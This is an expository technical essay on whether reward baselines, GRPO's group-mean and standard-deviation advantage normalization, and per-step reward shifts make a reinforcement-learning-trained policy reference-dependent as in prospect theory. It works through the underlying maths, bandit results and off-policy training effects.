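# Reward baselines, advantage normalization and group-relative rewards: when they make a trained agent reference-dependent

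## Reference points, risk attitudes and how a reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring each result with a number called a reward, and adjusting the program so that well-scored behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers train game-playing agents, robots and large language models this way. Before adjusting the program, many methods compare the reward with the average the program has been earning or with the scores of other attempts at the same task, or use the attempt's rank among those attempts instead. The program then becomes more likely to repeat attempts that did better than the comparison and less likely to repeat those that did worse, even when both earned a positive reward.

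People judge outcomes in a similar way. An unexpected tax deduction from a monthly pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the employee still gets paid. Economists and psychologists call this reference dependence, and it affects what people choose as well as how they feel. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) applies the idea to training language models to satisfy several constraints at once. Its method treats training scores as gains and losses in the psychological sense and gives the losses more weight. But a comparison in the training rule does not necessarily make the trained program's preferences reference-dependent. In some methods, the comparison value cancels out. Telling these cases apart requires an exact definition of reference dependence and some detail on how a reward changes a program.

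### Gains and losses from a movable point

Expected utility theory is the standard economic account of choice under risk. In this theory, a person assigns a utility to each final state, such as her total wealth after a gamble, weights the utilities by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest sum. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed that people instead assign value to changes from a reference point. This is usually what a person already has, but it can also be what she expected or hoped for. In one of the paper's examples, an entrepreneur who loses a little in a slump while his competitors lose a lot may count his small loss as a gain.

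Their cleanest evidence comes from two questions put to separate groups of about 70 people. The first group imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds, then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. In this group, 84% chose the sure 500. The second group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% took the gamble. Both groups faced the same choice in final terms, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Only the starting bonus differed, and with it the point from which people counted gains and losses. The money was hypothetical, and each group saw only one version, so the data show that the majority preference reversed but not whether any individual's would.

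Loss aversion means a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Diminishing sensitivity means a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point. For example, the step from a gain of 100 to a gain of 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and the same holds for losses. Diminishing sensitivity makes the theory's value curve concave above the reference point and convex below it, and loss aversion makes the curve steeper below than above.

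Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the curve. They had 25 graduate students make long series of choices between gambles and sure sums, and fitted a power function to each student's answers. With the median estimates, an outcome that lies x above or below the reference point has the value

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

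The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. The example below omits them because they obscure the part that matters for training rules. Including them widens the margins at references of 0 and 100 but doesn't change either choice.

One option pays a sure 50, and the other is a gamble with an even chance of paying 100 or 0. Both pay 50 on average. With the reference point at 0, the sure 50 is worth 50^0.88 = 31.3, and the gamble is worth half of 100^0.88, or 28.8. With the reference point at 100, the sure 50 is a loss of 50, and the gamble is an even chance of losing 100 or losing nothing.

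| Reference point | Value of the sure 50 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 28.8 | sure 50 |
| 50 | 0 | −19.5 | sure 50 |
| 100 | −70.4 | −64.7 | gamble |

The payoffs are the same in every row. In the top and bottom rows, the outcomes are all gains or all losses, so the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options or neither and doesn't affect the choice. The choice differs between those two rows because of diminishing sensitivity alone. Loss aversion can affect the choice only in the middle row, where the gamble can land on either side of the reference point. The agent switches to the gamble when the reference point passes about 83, so moving it from 0 to 50 changes every value in the table but not the choice. If one shift leaves a choice unchanged, that is therefore only weak evidence that an agent has no reference point.

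### A fixed taste for or against risk

An agent can be risk-averse or risk-seeking without having a reference point. For example, if an agent values a final amount at its square root, the sure 50 is worth 7.07 to it and the gamble is worth 5, so it takes the sure 50. Describing the options as shortfalls from 100 doesn't change its choice, because the final amounts are still 50, 100 and 0. An agent that values a final amount at its square takes the gamble, however the options are described.

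Kahneman and Tversky draw the contrast with larger sums. Under expected utility theory with a concave utility curve, a person should prefer owning 100,000 dollars for certain to even chances of owning 95,000 or 105,000, whether she currently has 95,000 or 105,000. Their respondents' answers suggest that the preference does depend on what she currently has.

A change in wealth can look like a change in reference point. Someone with a concave utility may refuse a bet when poor and accept it when rich, but her final outcomes have changed too. Part of the classic evidence has this weakness. Students in the 1992 experiment named the sum x that would make an even chance of losing 50 dollars or winning x as good as an even chance of losing 20 dollars or winning 50. The median answer was 112 dollars, so 30 dollars of extra loss needed 62 dollars of extra gain. When the experimenters raised the given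 payoffs by 70 dollars, which turned them all into gains, lowering the smaller payoff by 30 dollars required raising the larger one by only 29. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a model with distorted probabilities and no reference point cannot produce so large an effect. A curved utility of wealth could in principle produce it, but the curve would have to be implausibly sharp over 70 dollars. The question pair with the starting bonuses rules out this explanation because the final outcomes match exactly.

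It is also easy to mistake a kink in the utility curve for a reference point. The 1979 paper notes that a person who needs 60,000 dollars to buy a house may have a utility that rises steeply near that sum. Below the threshold she behaves as if she were facing losses, but the threshold is a fixed final outcome, and describing her options differently does not move it. Similarly, a training rule with a fixed cut-off only gives the agent an oddly shaped risk attitude, unless someone moves the cut-off or finds that it moves by itself.

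### From a reward to a changed policy

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the prompt and the text so far. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over an episode. Language-model training often gives a single reward for the whole response, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, in which case the return equals that reward.

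Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y, θ for the policy's adjustable parameters, and R(x, y) for the reward. The usual goal is a high average reward, J(θ). For one prompt, J is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible responses, and the direction in which to change θ is the gradient of that sum. Nobody can list all possible responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

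∇J(θ) = average over sampled responses of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, follows it directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes REINFORCE as a loop that samples an episode, computes its return, and moves the parameters along ∇ log π multiplied by the return. The term ∇ log π is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely, so the update makes that response more likely when the return is positive and less likely when it is negative.

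In a simple example, a policy chooses equally often between response A, which earns 1, and response B, which earns 0.5, and θ is the log-odds of A. Before scaling by the step size, drawing A moves θ by 1 × 0.5 = +0.5, and drawing B moves it by −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Drawing B therefore makes B likelier, even though it is the worse response, but A's updates are larger, so θ rises by 0.125 on average. If 0.75 is subtracted from both rewards, either draw moves θ by +0.125, so the average step is the same but no longer varies between draws. The subtracted number is called a baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) states that any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the gradient unbiased.

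The advantage is the signed score that multiplies a response's update. In the simplest case, it is the reward minus the baseline. When the baseline is near the policy's own average reward, responses that do better than usual have a positive advantage and those that do worse have a negative one. The analogy with gains and losses comes from this zero point.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long a standard method for language models, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper device under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of G responses (64 in the report's main training run), a reward model scores them, and the scores r_1 to r_G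 supply their own yardstick:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the group's rewards spread around their mean. Every token of response i receives the same A_i. The numerator alone is the mean-centred advantage, and the full fraction is the standardized advantage.

GRPO's full objective also averages over the length of each response and limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. It includes a penalty that keeps the policy's probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of the model, called the "reference model". This model is not a reference point, because outcomes are not counted as gains or losses against it.

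The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as depending entirely on a response's value relative to its peers. In the 50-or-gamble example, this can reverse the sign of the advantage for the same payoff. Suppose that in a group of four, one response takes the sure 50 and the other three take the gamble. If all three gambles pay 100, the group mean is 87.5, the standard deviation is 21.7, and the sure 50 counts as a loss, with an advantage of −1.73. If all three pay 0, the mean is 12.5 and the sure 50 counts as a gain, with an advantage of +1.73.

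Those groups arise by chance and equally often, so the sure 50's advantages in them cancel. The same is true of the two mixed cases, in which one or two of the gambles pay. Averaged over all possible groups, the sure 50 and the gamble each have an advantage of exactly zero, so training pushes the policy towards neither. The sign of the advantage does flip between individual updates, but these flips don't affect the preference the policy learns, at least for a gamble as symmetric as this one.

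### A test for every case

The human experiments suggest a way to judge a training rule. We can keep the payoffs and probabilities of the options fixed, change only what the outcomes are compared with (the baseline, the other responses in the group, or a threshold), and see whether the policy learns to choose differently between those options.

The options must stay fixed in this test because changing them can change what any reward maximizer chooses. A policy will learn to choose a reward of 50 over 0 but not over 100, which is not evidence of reference dependence. With groups, a fairer test is to add a third kind of response and check whether its presence reverses the learned choice between the original two. The test concerns the direction of the average update and the policy it leads to, rather than a single run, because a poor baseline can make learning slow and erratic, and a short run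 may then end at the wrong policy through noise.

The comparison value may leave the objective unchanged. If it cancels on average or only rescales the step, the policy still learns whatever earns the highest average reward. The update rule then shows spurious reference dependence, because it computes gains and losses from a zero point, but the preferences the policy learns do not depend on where that point is.

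A rule can also change the objective without creating a reference point. The effective objective, which is the quantity that the average update increases, then differs from average reward. It may favour safe options, long shots or answers of one particular kind, but moving the comparison value while holding the outcomes fixed does not change its ranking. The agent has acquired a risk attitude, like the agent with the square-root utility, or some other fixed distortion.

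The remaining verdict is reference dependence proper, where the agent's learned choice between the same options depends on what they were compared with. In the table above, the choice changes when the reference changes from 50 to 100.

The formula for an advantage does not by itself show which verdict applies. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares several common advantages, all of which subtract an estimate of the expected reward from the reward received. Subtracting a learned prediction, as in the PPO variant the paper studies, gives an unbiased gradient of average reward, and so does subtracting the mean reward of the other responses in the group. The mean-centred advantage gives a gradient proportional to the unbiased one, while the standardized advantage gives a biased one. Bias here means that the effective objective may differ from average reward, but it does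 not show whether the difference amounts to a risk attitude or to a reference point.

### Two verdicts, one for training and one for the policy

In GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, rewards, group means and advantages exist only inside the training loop, and the policy is the sole output. When someone later asks the trained model to choose between a sure 50 and a gamble, the model receives a prompt, without a group of rival answers or a mean reward. The comparisons made in training can affect its choice only through the parameters they helped shape, so a conclusion about whether the update is reference-dependent does not automatically apply to the policy.

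Suppose a training rule scored each payoff with the value function above and a reference point of 100. The policy would learn to take the gamble, whereas with a reference point of 0 it would learn to take the sure 50, so the rule is reference-dependent by the test. But a policy that has learned to take the gamble may keep taking it however a tester frames the payoffs, and its choices then look like ordinary risk-seeking. For its reference point to move after training, the policy has to receive information about where that point now lies. The wording of a prompt could supply this information, as can the running total of rewards in tasks with many steps. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) trains agents on an objective with an explicit reference point and shows that the best policy may need that total as an input.

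Conversely, a model can show reference-dependent behavior that reinforcement learning did not cause. A language model could have picked up human habits about gains and losses from the large amount of human writing it was trained on earlier, even if every later update was neutral. A framing effect in a finished model is therefore only weak evidence about the advantage formula until someone trains a second model from the same starting point with a different formula and finds the effect weaker or absent.

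## Subtracting a baseline from the return or from each step's reward

An engineer can subtract a number once from an episode's total reward, or subtract it from the reward at every step. A number subtracted once from the total is a baseline, and on average it doesn't change the learned preferences if the policy learns from its own fresh samples. Subtracting the number at every step can permanently change what the agent does, because the total subtracted grows with the length of the episode, so a ten-step episode loses ten times as much as a one-step episode.

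### Why a baseline cancels

Take one prompt x and a baseline b whose value doesn't depend on which response the policy happens to draw. The average update is the average of (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's responses. Leaving aside the minus sign, the part that contains b is

b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all responses y. The first step uses the same identity as the policy gradient itself. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline therefore drops out of the average update, however large it is.

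The baseline may depend on the prompt or on the policy's recent average reward, as long as it doesn't depend on the sample whose reward it is subtracted from. In a task with many steps, the same argument applies to each decision separately. The usual baseline is then the value function, which gives the current policy's average return from the current state. Baselines have been part of REINFORCE from the start. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the algorithm's name to a formula in which "offset reinforcement" means the reward minus a baseline.

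Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions with rewards 2 and 1, and computes their probabilities from two adjustable scores called logits. Before scaling by the step size, drawing the first action changes the first action's logit by half the advantage, and drawing the second changes that same logit by minus half the advantage.

| Baseline | Push on the first logit after drawing the first action | Push on the first logit after drawing the second action | Average push |
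|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −4 | +4.5 | +0.25 |

With a baseline of 0, both payoffs count as gains, and with a baseline of 10, both count as losses. In the bottom row, every draw therefore makes the drawn action less likely, even when it is the better one. The first action's logit falls by 4 when the policy draws that action and rises by 4.5 when it draws the other. Each happens half the time, so the average change is still 0.25. The baseline changes the noise around that average. With a baseline of 0, the trainer has to average 9 draws before the typical error is as small as the average change. With a baseline of 10, it takes 289 draws, and with a baseline of 1.5, a single draw gives the exact answer.

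The baseline cancels because the update is linear in the reward. Suppose the two actions are the sure 50 and the even chance of 100 or 0. Both have an average advantage of 50 − b, so the average update to the sure 50's logit is zero whether b is 0, 50 or 100. If the trainer instead passed each difference from the reference point through Tversky and Kahneman's value curve, the average update would be +0.6 with a reference point of 0 and −1.4 with a reference point of 100. Plain subtraction applies no such curve, so it only appears to introduce reference dependence.

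The gradient of average reward already includes a comparison with the average, whether or not anyone subtracts a baseline. For a policy with one logit per action, the average gradient for a logit is the action's probability times its reward minus the policy's current average reward. In the example, this is 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25. The comparison arises because the probabilities must add up to 1, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely. A baseline near the average only brings the gradient estimate from each sampled action closer to the average over many samples.

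Because of this built-in comparison, adding a third response can make an agent look reference-dependent to someone who checks only the next step. Suppose response A earns a reward of 2 and has probability 10%, B earns 1 with probability 50%, and C earns 0 with probability 40%. The average reward is 0.7, so the push on A's logit is 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 and the push on B's is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. B gains on A in this step, although A has the higher reward. Without C, and with A and B in the same proportion, the average would be 1.17 and the pushes would be about +0.14 for A and −0.14 for B. C therefore reverses which response gains in this step but not the final result, because the average rises above 1 as C's probability shrinks, and from then on B's push is negative. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, cite a proof that exact updates of this kind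 converge to a best policy, though they may spend a very long time on a plateau first.

### The group mean as a baseline

The group mean in GRPO includes the reward of the response being scored. A high reward therefore raises its own baseline a little, so the proof above does not directly cover this case. The proof does cover the leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean reward of the other responses in the group, because the policy draws the responses independently and the other rewards do not depend on the response being scored.

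The two baselines turn out to give the same update up to a constant. Write μ for the group mean and b_i for the mean of the other G − 1 rewards. The group's total reward is r_i + (G − 1) · b_i, and dividing this by G gives μ. Subtracting μ from r_i then gives

r_i − μ = ((G − 1) / G) · (r_i − b_i)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this identity for any group of two or more responses. In the earlier group where one response took the sure 50 and three gambles paid 100, the sure response's mean-centred advantage was 50 − 87.5 = −37.5. Measured against the mean of the other three, its advantage is 50 − 100 = −50, and three quarters of that is −37.5.

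Including a response in its own comparison therefore multiplies every advantage by the same factor, 1/2 in a group of two and 63/64 in a group of 64. A larger step size makes up for this. This is why Bereket and Leskovec could describe the mean-centred advantage as proportional to an unbiased one. If a trainer used groups of different sizes for different prompts, the factor would give prompts with small groups somewhat less weight, but it wouldn't change the ranking of responses to any one prompt.

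A policy trained with mean-centred advantages learns by comparing each response with its other attempts, but the effect of this comparison cancels out in expectation. This result requires two conditions. First, each response's reward must depend only on that response, so the result fails if a trainer scores responses by their rank in the group. Second, nothing in the formula except the group mean may vary with the group, which rules out dividing by the group's standard deviation.

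### Which action a policy settles on

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a baseline is neither a penalty nor an extra reward and changes only the variance of the gradient estimate. This is true of the average update from a given policy, but it is too simple for a whole training run because each update also affects what the policy samples next.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this with bandits, tasks where the agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions ("arms") and collects its reward. They mostly used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the advantage by the probability of the drawn action, so a rare draw moves the policy a long way. In their simplest task, one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. With a baseline of −1, drawing the worse arm gives an advantage of +1, so the policy becomes more likely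 to draw it again. After a few unlucky early draws, the policy can keep reinforcing the worse arm until it stops trying the better one. In 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% ended on the worse arm. They prove that with any fixed negative baseline there is some chance of drawing the worse arm forever. With a fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1, every draw of either arm moves the policy towards the better one.

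To rule out noise as the cause of these failures, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines with identical variance, which they made by shifting the minimum-variance baseline up and down by the same amount. They tested both on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best arm less than 1% of the time. Some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 arm with the lower baseline, while all of them found the best arm with the higher one. The minimum-variance baseline also led some runs to the wrong arm. Using the policy's own average reward as the baseline led all runs to the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

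This happens because the baseline affects the sign of the advantage. When the baseline is low, nearly every sampled action has a positive advantage, so training reinforces whichever actions happened to be sampled. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which shifts probability toward other actions and keeps the policy exploring.

Mei and colleagues explain why the average reward makes a good baseline for natural policy gradient. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, repeated draws of a mediocre action make the other actions' probabilities fall exponentially, and the policy may never draw the best action again. With the baseline, the advantage of drawing the mediocre action shrinks towards zero as the policy settles on it, because the average reward approaches that action's reward. The other actions' probabilities then fall no faster than 1/t, where t is the number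 of steps, which is slow enough that the policy keeps drawing all of them. With suitably chosen step sizes, it reaches a best action with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so Mei and colleagues attribute the benefit to less aggressive steps.

Early commitment differs from the reference dependence that Kahneman and Tversky found. The baseline affects how often a run ends on the worse arm, but moving the zero point has not made the policy rank 0.7 above 1. The policy has stopped collecting evidence about the arm with reward 1, and which arm it gets stuck on depends largely on its starting point and the luck of its first draws. In the two-arm experiment, most runs with the bad baseline still found the better arm. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, by contrast, reversed their majority choice even though they could see both options. The strongest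 failures also occur with natural policy gradient, whereas Chung and colleagues prove convergence for the ordinary policy gradient in the two-arm task. I expect weaker versions of the effect in larger models, but the bandit results don't establish how large it would be.

### Learning from older samples

The neutrality proof also requires the samples to come from the policy being updated. In practice they often don't. Generating and scoring responses is slow, so trainers reuse old ones or have several machines sample from slightly outdated copies of the model. This is called off-policy training, and the policy that produced the samples is called the behaviour policy.

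The proof fails at its first step because the sum now weights ∇ log π(y | x) by the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it is no longer the gradient of a constant. For a policy with one logit per response, the sum equals the behaviour policy's probabilities minus the current policy's, which is the direction back towards the behaviour policy. Lowering the baseline pulls the current policy more in this direction, and raising it pushes the policy away. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a lowered baseline as regularization towards the sampling policy, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes it as imitation of an older version of the model.

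Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, calculated where such training ends if the old samples stay fixed. When no reward lies below the baseline V, and V is below the behaviour policy's average reward, the final probability of a response is proportional to

(its frequency in the old samples) × (its reward − V)

Suppose the action paying 2 makes up 30% of the old samples and the action paying 1 makes up 70%. With V = 0, their weights are 0.6 and 0.7, so the trained policy chooses the better action 46% of the time. With V = 0.5, the weights are 0.45 and 0.35, and it chooses the better action 56% of the time. With V = 1, it always does. Raising the baseline above 0.25 reverses which action the policy favours, even though the payoffs and samples stay the same.

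This training rule is reference-dependent by the test of keeping the options fixed and moving the comparison value, and the baseline has become part of the effective objective. The rule is still very different from prospect theory, because the reward enters linearly. If a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or 0 are equally common in the old samples, they get equal weights at every baseline. The baseline sets the balance between copying old behaviour and following the rewards, but it creates no preference for or against risk.

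Drawing new samples can also undo the effect. If the trainer in the example keeps V at 0 but draws new samples from the trained policy and repeats the procedure, the odds of the better action double again, and its probability rises from 46% to 63%. Arnal and colleagues prove that when the baseline is below the behaviour policy's average reward, each such round never lowers the average reward, and that a low enough baseline eventually leads to the best reward. However, progress is slow when the baseline is very low.

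The result changes abruptly when the baseline is at or above that average. The policy then usually ends on a single response, which is not necessarily the best one. If the baseline is exactly at the average, the policy ends on the response with the largest product of frequency and advantage. It therefore favors a response that makes up half the samples and exceeds the baseline by 0.1 over one that makes up 2% of them and exceeds it by 0.9.

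Arnal and colleagues looked for the same break in language models. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and refreshed the behaviour policy only every 250 steps. All seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the group mean as the baseline collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. This is a large effect for a shift that does nothing on average with fresh samples, though the long delay between refreshes makes it a demanding case.

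It is less clear whether the lowered baseline also gives better models. The paper reports that it beat GRPO, but calls its comparison inconclusive. In a separate comparison from *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 against GRPO's 46.4 over seven mathematics tests, but did worse on all three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME.

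The trainer can restore neutrality with importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's update by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the behaviour policy's. The behaviour policy's probabilities then cancel, so the original proof applies again. But the ratio for a whole response is a product of one factor per token, so its variance can grow exponentially with the response's length.

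Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, require only that an update leave an already optimal policy unchanged on average. Within the broad class of updates they study, this takes either importance weights over the whole response, or one particular baseline together with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With the penalty, every response has the same penalized reward at the optimum. If the baseline equals that reward, every advantage is zero, whichever policy generated the samples. Any other baseline leaves nonzero advantages, which move the policy off the optimum unless importance weights correct for them.

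Cao and colleagues also give a reason for moving it on purpose. A constant downward shift makes the policy cautious about responses that the old samples hardly cover, which this literature calls pessimism. This caution is about missing data and would apply equally to a safe response that the old samples rarely contain, although an observer might mistake it for timidity.

### Subtracting from every step

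In some tasks the agent's own choices determine how long the episode lasts. Let an agent choose between staying, which pays 1 a step for ten steps, and leaving, which takes one step and pays 4. Staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 4. A baseline of 8 subtracted from the return gives advantages of 2 and −4, and the agent still learns to stay. Subtracting 0.8 from each step's reward has a different result:

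| Subtracted per step | Total for staying | Total for leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | stay |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | stay |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | leave |

Staying loses 8 and leaving loses 0.8. The agent switches from staying to leaving when the subtraction passes two thirds of a point per step. More training or data won't make it stay, because leaving earns more under the new rewards.

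Adding a constant to each step's reward favors staying instead. If the return for leaving were 12, the agent would leave, but a bonus of 0.5 a step would raise the return for staying to 15 and for leaving to only 12.5, so the agent would stay. In his lectures on practical deep reinforcement learning, John Schulman, PPO's lead author, recommended as a rule of thumb rescaling the rewards but not shifting their mean, because a shift affects the agent's "will to live". Rescaling keeps the options in the same order. For example, halving every reward turns returns of 10 and 4 into 5 and 2.

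The problem can arise even when nobody shifts the reward on purpose. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier tries to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent gets more reward when its behaviour passes for the expert's. In their 2018 paper on Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that common formulas for this reward have a fixed sign. The agent gains by prolonging the episode if the reward is always positive, even when it imitates badly, and by ending the episode early if the reward is always negative. With an always-positive reward, an agent that keeps a simulated robot upright may seem to have learned from the expert when it has mostly learned to collect a reward for each step. Their remedy was to learn a reward for the time after the episode ends instead of treating that time as worth zero.

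A language model also decides how long its episode lasts, since it ends a response by producing a stop token. Subtracting a constant from a single reward for the whole response is an ordinary baseline, but subtracting 0.001 for every token penalises length. Suppose a careful answer takes 900 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while a guess takes 100 tokens and is right 30% of the time. The penalty lowers the careful answer's expected reward from 0.9 to 0 and the guess's from 0.3 to 0.2, so training favours the guess.

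The same subtraction is safe when the task never ends. Reinforcement learning usually handles these tasks by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Subtracting c from every reward then lowers the value of every action in every state by c / (1 − γ). *Reward Centering* (2024) uses this to improve learning by subtracting the average reward. With γ = 0.99 and an average reward of 1, this lowers every value by 100, which may be far more than the differences between actions that the agent has to learn. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) shows that subtracting the lowest possible reward from all rewards also leaves the advantages unchanged. Both results require every action to lose the same amount, which isn't the case when some actions can end the task early.

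Some tasks that seem to end can be rewritten as continuing ones. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) does this with standard simulated robots and video games by treating a reset as an ordinary step with an added penalty. In some versions, the agent can trigger the reset itself. If leaving sends our agent back to the start with a penalty of 5, then leaving repeatedly earns −1 a step, while staying still earns 1. Subtracting 0.8 from each step's reward changes these to −1.8 and 0.2. Staying is still better by 2 a step, because the subtraction now continues after the agent leaves.

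In the original ten-step example, the agent leaves because a reward maximizer can earn more elsewhere, not because its expectations have risen. Leaving earns 4 and saves nine steps. If each of those steps is worth 0.8 elsewhere, leaving is worth 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, against 10 for staying. Someone with a paid job might leave a queue for the same reason, without feeling the wait as a loss.

A charge per step differs from a psychological reference point, even if one views the payoffs the designer cares about as still 10 and 4 and only the comparison value as having moved. The charge can only affect choices between options that take different amounts of time. If the sure 50 and the gamble both take one step, subtracting 0.8 or 80 from each reward lowers both averages equally, and the agent's choice doesn't change. A psychological reference point can reverse that choice, as in the table of values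 for the two options. If the trainer instead subtracts a running average of the agent's past rewards in a task that can end early, an agent with higher past rewards faces a higher charge for time and may leave sooner. This could look like habituation, but the agent's choices between equally long options still don't depend on its past rewards.

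## Dividing by the group's spread on right-or-wrong tasks

GRPO's original formula divides each mean-centred advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The proof that baselines are neutral doesn't cover this step. Its effect is easiest to calculate on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The division leaves the goal of training unchanged on a single prompt, but across many prompts it gives extra weight to those the model almost never or almost always gets right. This can change what a model with limited capacity learns.

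### The arcsine objective

A prompt's success rate p is the probability that the policy answers it correctly. The average reward on that prompt is p, so the policy gradient is ∇p. Mean-centred advantages follow this gradient up to a constant factor, and over many prompts they increase the average success rate.

A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p) and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In a very large group, the measured standard deviation is almost exactly this number. Every response to the prompt then has the same divisor, so the average update with standardized advantages is

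∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The effective objective is therefore the function of p whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That function is 2 arcsin(√p), where arcsin(x) is the angle whose sine is x. To check this, note that arcsin(x) has a slope of 1/√(1 − x²), which is 1/√(1 − p) when x = √p, and that √p has a slope of 1/(2√p). The product of the two slopes, doubled, is 1/√(p(1 − p)). So

average standardized update = ∇[2 arcsin(√p)]

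*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) both derive this result. The result applies to fresh samples and leaves out the other terms in GRPO's objective.

The arcsine curve keeps rising from p = 0 to p = 1, so on a single prompt the policy maximizes it by always answering correctly, which also maximizes p. Davis and Recht add that for any number of prompts, a model flexible enough to answer them all correctly has the same optimum under either objective. They compare choosing between the objectives to choosing between standard loss functions for classifiers, which penalize errors differently but often produce similar classifiers.

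Real models don't reach that optimum, and an update that helps with one prompt can hurt with another. For example, an update might raise a hard prompt's success rate from 0.02 to 0.08 and lower a medium-difficulty prompt's from 0.50 to 0.42.

| Prompt | Success rate before | Success rate after | Change in success rate | Change in 2 arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.06 | +0.29 |
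| Middling | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Sum | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.02 | +0.13 |

This trade lowers average accuracy from 0.26 to 0.25, so training with mean-centred advantages would discourage it. Training with standardized advantages in large groups would encourage it until accuracy on the middling prompt had fallen to about 0.36.

The curve is symmetric, so raising an almost solved prompt from 0.92 to 0.98 also adds 0.29. Dividing by the spread is therefore a poor way to focus training on hard prompts, because it gives easy ones just as much extra weight. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to choose the weights deliberately. The trainer picks any smooth curve of p as the objective and multiplies each mean-centred advantage by the curve's slope at the group's measured success rate. For example, multiplying GRPO's standardized advantages by the group's failure rate keeps the extra weight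 on hard prompts and removes it from easy ones. The developers of the language model Kimi 1.5 similarly sampled prompts more often the more the model failed them. Some curves change the goal even on a single prompt. If the trainer adds a large enough bonus for being undecided between right and wrong, the objective is highest at a success rate below 1.

### Why this is not a reference point

The arcsine curve is concave below one half, where its slope falls, and convex above, where its slope rises. For the same average success rate, the arcsine total is therefore higher when rates below one half are equal and when rates above one half are unequal. Two prompts at 0.3 have a higher total than one at 0.1 and one at 0.5, while one at 0.5 and one at 0.9 have a higher total than two at 0.7.

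This resembles a risk attitude, but the arcsine curve applies to a success rate, which is an average over outcomes, whereas a utility curve applies to each outcome before averaging. With rewards of 0 and 1, there can also be no risk preference within one prompt, because two options with the same average reward have the same chance of success and so the same distribution of rewards. If one kind of response is right 60% of the time and another 40%, their average standardized advantages in a large group are 0.6 − p and 0.4 − p, both divided by the same number, so the better response always ranks first. With more than two possible rewards, the division can change the ranking on a single prompt. This happens for gambles with rare large losses and for language models that learn to forecast, where the division makes the models overconfident.

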